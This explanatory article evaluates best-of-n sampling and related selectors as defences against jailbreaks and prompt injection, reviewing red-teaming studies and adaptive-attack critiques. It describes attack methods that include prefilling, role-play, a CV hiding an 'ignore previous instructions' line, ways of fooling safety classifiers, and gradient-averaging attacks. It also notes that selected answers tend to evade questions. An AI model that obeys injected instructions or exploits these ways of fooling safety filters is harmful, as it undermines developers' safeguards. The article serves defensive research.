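# Best-of-n sampling as a defence against adversarial prompts

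## How best-of-n sampling works and what it would defend against

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to one prompt, a second program scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring response. Developers adopted the method to get better answers from a model without retraining it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) cites WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI described in 2021, as an early demonstration. The method might also make a model harder to attack. An attacker's clever wording sometimes gets a model to comply with a dangerous request it would normally refuse. If the model complies in some of its n responses and refuses in others, the second program could choose a refusal to return.

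### Why one prompt gives different responses

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model then chooses one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least probable tokens, as *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes. Each token depends on the text before it, so one early draw can change the rest of the response. For example, a response that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

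The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a harmful request has only two possible openings to its response, a refusal with probability 0.8 and a compliant answer with probability 0.2. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the refusal's probability rises to 0.94, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.67. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Moderate randomness is normal in everyday use. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ollama, a program for running open models on a personal computer, has a default temperature of 0.8.

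For selection, the whole response matters more than the token-by-token process that produces it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) treats a language model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over whole responses. For a harmful request, that distribution may include both refusals and harmful answers, and any single reply is one draw from it.

### The algorithm

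Given a prompt x, the system does the following:

1. It draws n responses, y1 to yn, independently from the model's distribution for x.
2. It computes a score r(x, y) for each response.
3. It returns the response with the highest score.

The n responses form the *candidate pool*, and whatever chooses among them is the *selector*. Setting n to 1 is the same as using the model normally. The model does not change, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the scoring model in this role as a reranker. Because the responses are drawn independently, a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. The method then mostly adds computation, with some extra waiting for the longest response to finish.

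The benefit of adding candidates diminishes quickly. Jacobson and colleagues convert each score into a win rate, the probability that a fresh draw from the same model would score lower. A single response has an expected win rate of 0.5. The best of n responses has an expected win rate of n/(n + 1), by a standard result on the maximum of uniform random numbers, so 8 candidates give 0.89 and 16 give 0.94. Going from 8 to 16 candidates therefore doubles the sampling computation but adds about five percentage points.

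### Four ways to choose

The description so far does not specify the selector, which is the main design choice for safety. The variants differ most on prompts where every candidate is unsafe.

In ordinary use the selector is a *reward model*, which developers train to score responses, usually from human judgements about which of two responses is better. This training teaches only relative preference. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the raw scores are not comparable across prompts, so no particular value means "good enough". Rho and Lee conclude that when every candidate is unacceptable, best-of-n returns the least bad one. On a harmful request it may not even do that, since a general preference score also rewards clear and complete answers, and the highest-scoring of eight harmful responses could be the most useful to the attacker. Selecting very hard on an imperfect score may also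 lower true quality, an effect researchers call *reward overoptimisation*.

A developer can instead rank responses by a safety score. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier from Meta that estimates whether a response poses a safety risk. If the whole pool is unsafe, the plain algorithm still returns the response that the classifier rates least unsafe. Ranking by safety alone also has a drawback on harmless prompts, because a refusal to explain how to boil an egg is safe and the score doesn't penalise it for being unhelpful.

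*Constrained best-of-n* combines the two scores. As defined by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, the system draws n candidates, uses a classifier called the *safety filter* to reject those whose safety score falls below a threshold, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward. If no candidate remains, the system *abstains*, which in practice means returning nothing or a standard refusal. With a perfect filter, the system abstains whenever every candidate is unsafe. If an imperfect filter passes one unsafe candidate and rejects the rest, the system returns that candidate however low its reward. Wachi and colleagues use the term *safety hacking* for cases where the system returns a response that passes the learned filter but is unsafe, so abstaining never counts as safety hacking.

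Rho and Lee enable abstention by changing the reward model's training data instead. Their human labellers may reject all the responses they are shown, and the training sets the value of that rejection at zero. A response then counts as acceptable for its prompt only if its reward is positive. Their system draws candidates in small batches, stops once a candidate clears the threshold, and can hand the query to a person if none does. They address acceptability in general, not just safety, but the mechanism also applies to safety.

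The fourth way is to look for agreement. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard form for problems with a definite answer, which is to sample several chains of reasoning and return the most common final answer. Counting doesn't work for free-form text, because two essays almost never match. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues therefore had a language model read the candidates and pick the one most consistent with the others. Qiu and colleagues see the same obstacle in safety, where questions are typically open-ended.

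Voting defences classify each response and count the verdicts. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several randomly altered copies of the incoming prompt, gets a response to each, and uses a simple check to label each response as jailbroken or not. If the jailbroken share exceeds a set margin, the system returns one of the jailbroken responses; otherwise it returns one of the others. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the altered prompts, and it refuses unless more than half of the responses comply. Both methods are related to best-of-n but aren't instances of it, because they vary the prompt. Both return a harmful answer even if only a bare majority of responses are harmful, so a vote is weaker than a good ranking on prompts where the attack usually works.

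A more elaborate scheme checks for agreement across different models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), the algorithm draws a candidate from one of several models at random and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few of those values divided by the average of all of them. The algorithm almost always rejects text that only one model would plausibly write. After a fixed number of failed rounds, it abstains. The guarantee is relative to the safest models in the group, and Kalai and colleagues state that if all the models produce unsafe outputs for a prompt, the procedure will as well.

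### The attacks

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a *jailbreak* as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. For a chatbot, that means a prompt written to make the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker might put the request inside a role-play or disguise it with an encoding.

In *prompt injection*, an application combines its developer's instructions with text from elsewhere, and an attacker controls that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This can work because the model only predicts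 the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. NIST calls such a case, where the attacker never types into the system directly, *indirect* prompt injection.

A jailbroken response usually contains something visibly dangerous, but a response such as "Approve this candidate" does not, so a classifier that looks for dangerous content would let it through. To catch it, the selector would have to check the response against the developer's instructions.

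Researchers measure jailbreaks by *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response graded harmful. This definition doesn't specify how to count repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates a version that averages success over all attempts from a version that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each request is tried five times and exactly one attempt succeeds, the first version gives 20% and the second gives 100%. The rate also depends on the grader, which decides what counts as harmful.

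A measured success rate also depends on whether the attacker has responded to the defence. A *fixed attack* is a set of prompts, or a procedure for making them, that stays the same whatever the defence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which applies twelve known jailbreak techniques, taken from published research and practitioners' reports, to 264 harmful requests. By design, it includes no techniques developed for the benchmark. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence under test. The natural adaptive attack against best-of-n is *selection-aware*, meaning that it targets the candidate pool or the selector as well as the single response. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) contains one, which searches for prompts that make the candidates more alike. A low success rate on a fixed set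 of prompts is weak evidence of security, because it can show that a defence helps against existing prompts, but a determined attacker will keep rewording them.

### Two numbers and one confusing name

The defender chooses n, the number of candidates the system generates for each reply, and the attacker chooses k, the number of times to query the whole system. Over k attempts, the system generates k times n responses, and the attacker sees k of them.

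*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) uses a similar name for an attack, in which the attacker submits the same harmful request in many randomly altered versions until one gets a harmful answer or the attempts run out. Its N counts the attacker's submissions, so it corresponds to k, not n. Both procedures search through random outputs for an extreme one, but the attacker changes the prompt each time and keeps the worst response, while the defender samples from a fixed prompt and tries to keep the best.

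### The basic calculation

Suppose that a single response to prompt x is unsafe with probability p, that the n draws are independent, and that the selector always returns a safe candidate when the pool contains one. The system then returns an unsafe response only when all n candidates are unsafe, which happens with probability p^n. With p = 0.3 and n = 8, this is about 0.00007, or 1 in 15,000.

The gain depends heavily on p. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million takes 12 candidates when p is 0.3, 132 when p is 0.9, and 1,375 when p is 0.99, and no number of candidates is enough when p is 1.

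Other selectors give different formulas, even if each candidate is still judged perfectly. Constrained best-of-n with a perfect filter never returns an unsafe response, and it abstains with probability p^n. Extra candidates only make abstention less likely, since one draw plus the filter would already be safe. A majority vote over eight draws from one prompt, with ties going to refusal, fails whenever five or more candidates are unsafe. This happens about 6% of the time for p = 0.3. For p = 0.7 it happens about 81% of the time, which is worse than the 70% failure rate of a single draw.

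The attacker's chance of success follows a formula of the same form, but repetition drives it towards one, whereas the defender's figure falls towards zero. If each attempt on the system succeeds with a fixed probability q, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

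Independence is the least troublesome of the conditions behind p^n, because the software draws each response separately once the prompt is fixed. How well best-of-n sampling works as a defence depends on how far two other assumptions hold under attack. The first is that the pool contains a safe candidate. This depends on p for the particular prompt, and the attacker will choose prompts for which p is high. The second is that the selector finds the safe candidate. Every real selector is a learned model that makes errors, and an attacker can search for them.

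## The case for selecting among candidates

One argument for selection is that it avoids retraining. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a newly discovered attack calls for new examples and another training run. A selector sits outside the model, so the developer can add one to a model already in use, and replace it when someone finds a way past it, without changing the model's weights. Some organisations can't retrain at all. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, studied defences for universities and small companies that run freely available models on their own hardware and can't afford to modify them.

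Selection shifts computation from training to use, because the system has to generate extra candidates for every reply. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model's weights so that its responses score higher under a reward model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that RLHF takes a lot of computation during training but little afterwards. The selector usually needs training data of its own, so selection reduces training only for the model that writes the responses.

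Supporters also argue that judging a response is easier than never writing a bad one. To be safe without a selector, a model has to avoid harmful text whatever the prompt, including prompts unlike anything in its training. A selector only has to recognise harmful text in a finished response. Suppose a jailbreak hides a request for bomb-making instructions inside a story. The story may get the model to comply, but the attack is useless unless the instructions appear in the response, where a selector can find them. Developers rely on this difference when they pair a large model with a small selector. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used a classifier with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to judge responses from a model with 8 billion.

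The claim most specific to best-of-n is that each added candidate lowers the risk, as in the p^n calculation. Extra candidates also let the developer use a strict filter, one that rejects anything doubtful, without refusing many honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 25% of harmless responses. With one candidate, a quarter of honest users get a refusal, but with five candidates and independent errors, the filter rejects all five only about once in 1,000 prompts.

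This applies only when the defender runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can generate responses without the selector, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method.

### Human attackers

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran an early test of whether selection helps against people who are trying to break a model. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make a chatbot behave badly in open-ended conversations. The workers made 38,961 attempts on four kinds of system, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

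- a plain language model, which received one example conversation to show it the format;
- a prompted model, which received 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a best-of-16 system, which drew its candidates from the prompted model;
- an RLHF model, which started as the prompted model and then went through further training.

The best-of-16 system and the RLHF model used the same kind of reward model. Ganguli and colleagues trained it mainly to predict which of two responses a worker would find less harmful. The experiment therefore compared using the reward model's scores to choose among responses with using them to train the language model. The researchers assigned workers to systems at random, and the workers didn't know which system they faced.

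After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. The best-of-16 system showed the two candidates that the reward model ranked highest. Even with a perfect ranking, the worker would see an unsafe response whenever at least 15 of the 16 candidates were unsafe. In this respect, the test was slightly harder for the system than ordinary use, where it would return only the top candidate and, with a perfect ranking, fail only if all 16 were unsafe.

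Each worker rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. By these ratings, best-of-16 was the hardest system to attack, and the prompted model was no harder than the plain one. This is the strongest part of the result for supporters of selection, because the best-of-16 candidates came from the same prompted model, so the improvement came from choosing among its responses.

Ganguli and colleagues also scored every reply with the reward model and recorded the lowest score in each conversation. On this measure, the RLHF model became harder to attack as it grew, while the best-of-16 system stayed about the same. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model matched the best-of-16 system without generating 16 candidates for each reply.

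However, the reward model's scores are weak evidence for either method. Picking the best of 16 responses by any score raises that score, whether or not the responses are safer, and RLHF also trains a model to raise it. The workers' ratings are separate from the selector, but they are noisy. Three reviewers later re-rated 1,000 of the workers' conversations with the largest prompted and RLHF models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

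The selector was also trained and tested on attacks from the same group of workers doing the same task, an advantage it might not have in public use. Its training data came from 17,739 attempts that the workers made for this purpose against the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. An attacker with a new approach would elicit responses less like those in the training data.

Ganguli and colleagues themselves suspect that evasive answers explain much of the result. When they read the conversations, they found that the best-of-16 systems tended to be harmless because they avoided the question. The reward model was trained partly on judgements of helpfulness, which should have counted against evasion, but apparently not by enough. The workers rated only whether they had made the chatbot say something bad, so a chatbot that dodged every question would have scored extremely well. Selection also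 did not eliminate failures. In one conversation, the best-of-16 system answered a harmful question at first and began to back away only as the requests got worse.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, defined failure more specifically. Their system, Sparrow, was a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot that could search Google for evidence. They trained it to follow 23 rules, ranging from not making threats to not claiming to have feelings. To test it, they showed a participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The participant then reported whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

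Sparrow drew eight candidates for each reply, four without search results and four with them. One reward model predicted how much people would like each candidate. Another estimated, for each rule, the probability that Sparrow had followed it. Sparrow returned the candidate with the highest combined score:

score = e^R / (e^R + e^A) × (q1 × q2 × … × qm)^(1/m)

Here R is the candidate's preference score, A is the average preference score of a set of other responses, and q1 to qm are the probabilities that Sparrow followed each of the m rules. The first factor rewards a high preference score and the second penalises likely rule violations.

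The penalty for breaking one rule is small. If m = 23 and a candidate is almost certain to break one rule (q = 0.01) but certain to follow the other 22, the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so the candidate loses only 18% of its score. If people would prefer it to an average response 73% of the time, it scores 0.60 and beats a candidate of average popularity that follows every rule, which scores 0.5. A safety filter with any reasonable threshold would have rejected the rule-breaking candidate.

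Participants got Sparrow to break the rule in 8% of their conversations. That version of Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with selection from eight candidates, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Glaese and colleagues also tested prompted and fine-tuned versions, and found that fine-tuning on good conversations and reinforcement learning each reduced violations compared with the prompted model. Selection made answers more popular with raters, whichever version produced the candidates. The version with both reinforcement learning and selection did best when popularity and resistance to attack were considered together. The study therefore offers clearer evidence that selection alone improves answers than that it reduces violations.

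Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of score matters. When they trained a model on the preference score alone, its answers became much more popular, but it broke more rules. Although this experiment involved training rather than selection, a selector that ranked candidates by the same score would favour the same kinds of answer.

Sparrow's resistance also varied by rule. The researchers' methods didn't reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. One likely reason is that the researchers had collected less data on these rules, to protect the people who would have read it. Another is that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support an answer on a medical or financial topic. The preference model gave high scores to answers with good evidence, so such an answer could be selected even though it broke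 a rule.

In both studies, attackers could read a refusal and try again over several turns, so their attacks adapted to the system's behaviour in a way that a fixed set of prompts can't. But the attackers had limited time and skill. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations and found that workers could complete at least two such sets an hour, or one conversation every six minutes or less. Some workers saved effort by reusing one template and changing a few words. The researchers' own informal testing found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data, including role-play attacks on the RLHF model. The workers also couldn't target the selector, because they didn't know whether there was one.

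### A strict filter and a visible score

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, showed their attackers the selector's output. They chose a simple task so that failures would be easy to recognise. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. A model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the candidates, and the selector, a classifier about a ninth of its size, estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury. The system returned a candidate that passed, or nothing if none of 100 candidates passed. This is constrained best-of-n without the final ranking by reward.

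The filter rejected any candidate with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected quality, because the system could draw again. When raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered sentences 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. During normal operation the filter rejected 50–60% of all candidates, so an accepted sentence took between two and two and a half draws on average.

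Stories may suit this approach unusually well, because many different sentences can continue a story. If a user asks a factual question and the filter wrongly rejects the correct answer, further draws may only produce the same answer. Ziegler and colleagues say that others would need to test whether strict thresholds work as well on open-ended tasks in general.

To measure reliability on ordinary prompts, Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new story excerpts with generated endings. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury, and the final classifier missed two. When the classifier rejects most candidates for a prompt, the system draws repeatedly, which gives a missed injury more chances to get through. The researchers therefore gave such prompts more weight when calculating the failure rate of the whole system. They estimated that the filtered system would introduce an injury on 2.2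 of every 100,000 prompts (95% interval 0 to 5.6). For their baseline classifier, which was trained without examples from attackers, the estimate was 3.0 (95% interval 0 to 7.0).

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the endings contained an injury, so filtering reduced failures roughly a thousandfold. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they depend on two missed sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger than their intervals. Even at the top of those intervals, filtering would have reduced failures more than three-hundredfold.

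The same classifier was far less reliable against people who were trying to fool it. Contractors edited a story on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They had to lower the score below the threshold while keeping an injury in the final sentence. Some also had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then added the successful attacks to the classifier's training data, a method known as *adversarial training*. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

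| | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training therefore doubled the time attackers needed, without any change to the generator. This fits the argument that a developer can improve the selector separately. But attacks were still quick. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure, whereas someone submitting ordinary prompts would need about 45,000 of them to expect one, at a rate of 2.2 failures per 100,000 prompts.

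The two figures measure different things. The contractors could edit the final sentence as well as the prompt, so they were attacking only the classifier. To break the whole system, an attacker would need a prompt that gets the generator to write a sentence that fools the classifier, and the generator might almost never do that, so the times probably understate how hard the full system was to break. Most real attackers also wouldn't see a live score.

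Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a harsher assessment in September 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Its researchers had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They wrote that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive in tone. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier killing. One of the researchers then used the same tool and, in about 40 minutes, wrote a sentence in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the sentence to pass.

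The researchers also suspected that some of the improvement in the table came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style rather than getting better at spotting injuries in general. If so, the extra training would add little resistance to an attacker with a different style.

The project supports the claim that judging is easy only for ordinary text. Its classifier, which had 304 million parameters and was small even then, was highly reliable on ordinary sentences but much less reliable on sentences designed to fool it. A larger classifier would do better, since many of the errors came from failing to understand the story. Ziegler and colleagues still expected the problem to remain much the same with larger models, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

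### More candidates against an automated attack

Ganguli and colleagues always drew 16 candidates, so their study can't show how protection grows with n. Qiu and colleagues measured this in 2025 with an automated attack. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response so that the model appears to have started complying, and the model continues from there. This attack only works on services that let users supply the start of a response.

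The target was Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and the selector was Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B. The attack supplied ten tokens, and the model added at most 32 more. The selector scored only the tokens the model added. The attack was fixed and was not adapted to the selector.

Qiu and colleagues compared best-of-n with two methods that search for a good response while generating it. *Beam search* keeps several partial responses, extends each in different ways, scores the results and continues with the best. *Monte Carlo tree search* also explores branching continuations, and can generate text ahead to estimate where each one leads. Both have improved results on reasoning problems, so one might expect them to find safe responses more efficiently too.

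In a preliminary test, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search defended less well than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of computation. At about 90 TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations), attack success was around 50% for best-of-n, 70% for beam search and 80% for Monte Carlo tree search.

Best-of-n needs less computation than search because it runs the selector less often. It scores each response once, when the response is complete. A search method scores partial responses at every step, and if it considers four ways to continue, it runs the selector four times. Even a small selector then accounts for a large part of the computation. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of continuations in beam search from two to four, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Best-of-n reached a lower attack success rate with less than a third of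 those 320 TFLOP.

The preliminary comparison is imprecise. It used a tenth of HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and the exact rates reported suggest about 32 prompts because they are all multiples of 1/32. With so few prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 percentage points either way, almost as wide as the gap between best-of-n and beam search. The main results are more reliable because they cover all of HEx-PHI (apparently 330 prompts, based on the published percentages) and 200 dangerous or offensive prompts from a set called Ai2 Refusals. Each method had the same average computing budget as best-of-n with 32 candidates.

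| Method | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

The methods rank in the same order on both sets, and best-of-n's advantage over the two standard search methods is now well outside the margin of error (about five points on HEx-PHI and six or seven on Ai2 Refusals). Selection reduced the success of an attack that the model's training had failed to stop.

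Saffron-1, the researchers' own method, keeps beam search but changes the selector. An ordinary reward model takes a piece of text and outputs one number. Saffron-1 uses a *multifurcation reward model*, which takes a partial response and outputs a number for every token that could come next. The search therefore runs the selector once per partial response, however many next tokens it compares.

To build this model, Qiu and colleagues ran Llama Guard on conversations and recorded its score after each token, about four million scores. They then trained a copy of Llama Guard to predict these scores one token in advance. Each training example contains only the token that came next, so the model's predictions are unreliable for tokens that never appear in the data. Saffron-1 therefore never chooses those tokens. It also saves computation by processing the shared beginning of several candidates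 only once.

With these changes, Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to 40%, compared with about 190 for the best of the other methods. The result supports the idea of using a selector, but it also suggests that generating complete responses and discarding all but one wastes compute.

Protection grew much more slowly with the number of candidates than a simple calculation predicts. If every HEx-PHI prompt had the same 89.7% chance of a harmful response and the selector made no mistakes, 32 independent candidates would leave an attack success rate of about 3%. The measured rate was 58.2%. On many prompts, either nearly every candidate was harmful or the selector chose a harmful one when a safe one was available. The published rates don't show how often each happened. Saffron-1 had a similar pattern. Each doubling of its search width from 1 to 64 cut attack success on HEx-PHI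 by between 5 and 12 percentage points, bringing it from 82.7% down to 33.6%.

Some features of the experiment make even these reductions hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues don't say who or what graded the final responses. If Llama Guard did, the same model chose and graded the responses, and part of the improvement could come from exploiting its errors. Responses were cut off after 32 new tokens, about a sentence or two, so one that opened with a warning and would have given the harmful details later would count as safe. The main tests also contained no harmless prompts, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

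The researchers address the worry about evasive answers with examples but no measurement. They compared Saffron-1 with a model that other researchers had trained to resist prefilling. About 77% of that model's responses contained the same stock refusal straight after the attacker's words. The quoted Saffron-1 responses are more varied, and some direct a user in distress to sources of help. This suggests that selection doesn't have to produce bland refusals, although the examples come from Saffron-1 and not from plain best-of-n.

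### When the model judges itself

A defender without a separate safety classifier could ask the model to judge its own candidates. Jaiswal and colleagues tested a version of this in February 2026. Their *voting defence* generates three to five responses to a prompt and has the target model label each one as safe or harmful. It then returns a response that matches the majority label. It chooses the more cautious option in a tie, and gives a standard refusal if every response looks unsafe.

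Researchers tested a voting defence and four others on six small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They took 74 attack prompts from online forums, code repositories and earlier research, and rewrote some to combine role-play with other techniques. With the voting defence, 10 or 11 of the 74 prompts (about 13–15%) succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B.

It's unclear from these rates whether voting helped, because Jaiswal and colleagues didn't run the same prompts without a defence. They had earlier tested both models without one, using 73 different jailbreak prompts, of which 8 succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B and 1 against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. Attack success was higher with voting than without it. But the later prompts were designed to be harder, and 18 of the 73 earlier attempts on each model had timed out without a response. These differences could entirely explain the higher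 rate.

The comparison between defences is more useful, since they all faced the same prompts. Voting did better overall than the weakest defence, a filter that searched incoming prompts for suspicious words and patterns. On the two models above, however, voting did worse than firmer safety instructions placed before the user's message. Those instructions brought attack success close to zero and needed only one response per prompt.

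The most effective defence overall was *self-examination*, in which the target model wrote one response and a judge model decided whether the user could see it. Despite the name, Jaiswal and colleagues used a designated judge, DeepSeek-R1, which they chose for its resistance to attack. No attack succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B or Qwen3 4B, and about 9.5% succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B.

In constrained best-of-n terms, self-examination is a safety filter with n = 1. A single response checked by a carefully chosen judge was safer than three to five responses judged by the target model itself. This suggests that a few extra candidates can't make up for a weak judge. It doesn't show that extra candidates are worthless, because the two defences differ in both the judge and the number of candidates.

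## The case that selection gives no lasting protection

Most of the evidence for selection comes from tests in which the attackers weren't trying to defeat it. Qiu and colleagues used a fixed attack, and the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study didn't know whether there was a selector. Critics argue that such results can't show that a defence will last, because attackers who learn about it will change their methods. This argument comes from research on machine learning security and is about defences in general, not best-of-n in particular.

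### The argument

A best-of-n system looks to a user like a single program that takes a prompt and returns a response. Let F(x) be the probability that this program returns an unsafe response to prompt x. With a perfect selector, F(x) is p^n, where p is the probability that a single sample for x is unsafe. The formula is more complicated with a real selector, but F(x) still depends on the prompt. An attacker can therefore search for prompts that make F(x) large, and the system's security depends on the largest value they can find.

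A benchmark of known jailbreaks measures the average of F over prompts that people wrote to defeat other systems. A high average shows that the system is weak, but a low average puts no upper limit on F, because the benchmark may not contain the prompts that work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

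Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest attacker, who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. Computer security researchers have long assumed such an attacker. On this view, testing can never prove that a defence is secure, and a developer can report at most that people tried hard to break it and failed.

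### Randomised image classifiers

The critics' main precedent is research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. To find such a change, the attacker computes a *gradient*, which measures how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would affect the classifier's output. The attacker adjusts every pixel in the direction that favours the wrong label, recomputes the gradient and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

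Some defenders added randomness to disrupt this search. For example, Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and placed it at random within a larger frame before classifying it. This hampers a simple search in the following way:

1. The attacker runs the image through the classifier and computes the gradient, which is correct only for the size and position drawn on that run.
2. The attacker changes the pixels to suit that draw.
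3. The next run uses a different size and position, so the new gradient may reverse part of the previous change.
4. After many steps the changes have partly cancelled out, and the classifier still labels the image correctly.

Xie and colleagues also tried choosing a few draws in advance and optimising against those. The resulting images fooled the classifier on the chosen draws but often failed on others, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. They thought attacking a much larger set of draws was computationally impossible.

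Athalye and colleagues attacked the average instead. Let L(x, r) measure how close image x comes to fooling the classifier under random draw r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m fresh draws at each step:

∇E[L(x, r)] = E[∇L(x, r)] ≈ (1/m) × [∇L(x, r1) + … + ∇L(x, rm)]

Averaging over m draws mostly cancels the effects specific to any one draw, leaving a change that helps the attacker under most draws. The random error is divided by the square root of m, so averaging 40 draws cuts it to about a sixth. The number of draws needed doesn't grow with the number of possible draws, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns defenders that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder.

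This attack reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' classifier from 32.8% to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked by making gradients less useful. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

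After this, researchers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, almost all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. One of them, Mixup Inference, averages the classifier's output over 15 random blends of the image with other images. One classifier was 42.5% accurate under attack without Mixup Inference and, in the developers' adaptive test, about 57% accurate with it. That test ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished images. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so nearly all the apparent benefit disappeared.

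They also broke EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three versions of a classifier that differ in numerical precision. They averaged the three versions' outputs and attacked the average, which cut accuracy to 1.5%. The developers' own attack had cut accuracy only to 13.5%, with pixel changes about three times as large.

Unlike defences that rely on randomness alone, best-of-n combines several draws. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show that combining can provide real protection. They studied *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Using the same noise every time made the method predictable, but with about five copies or more it resisted gradient attacks just as well, so the protection came from the vote rather than the randomness.

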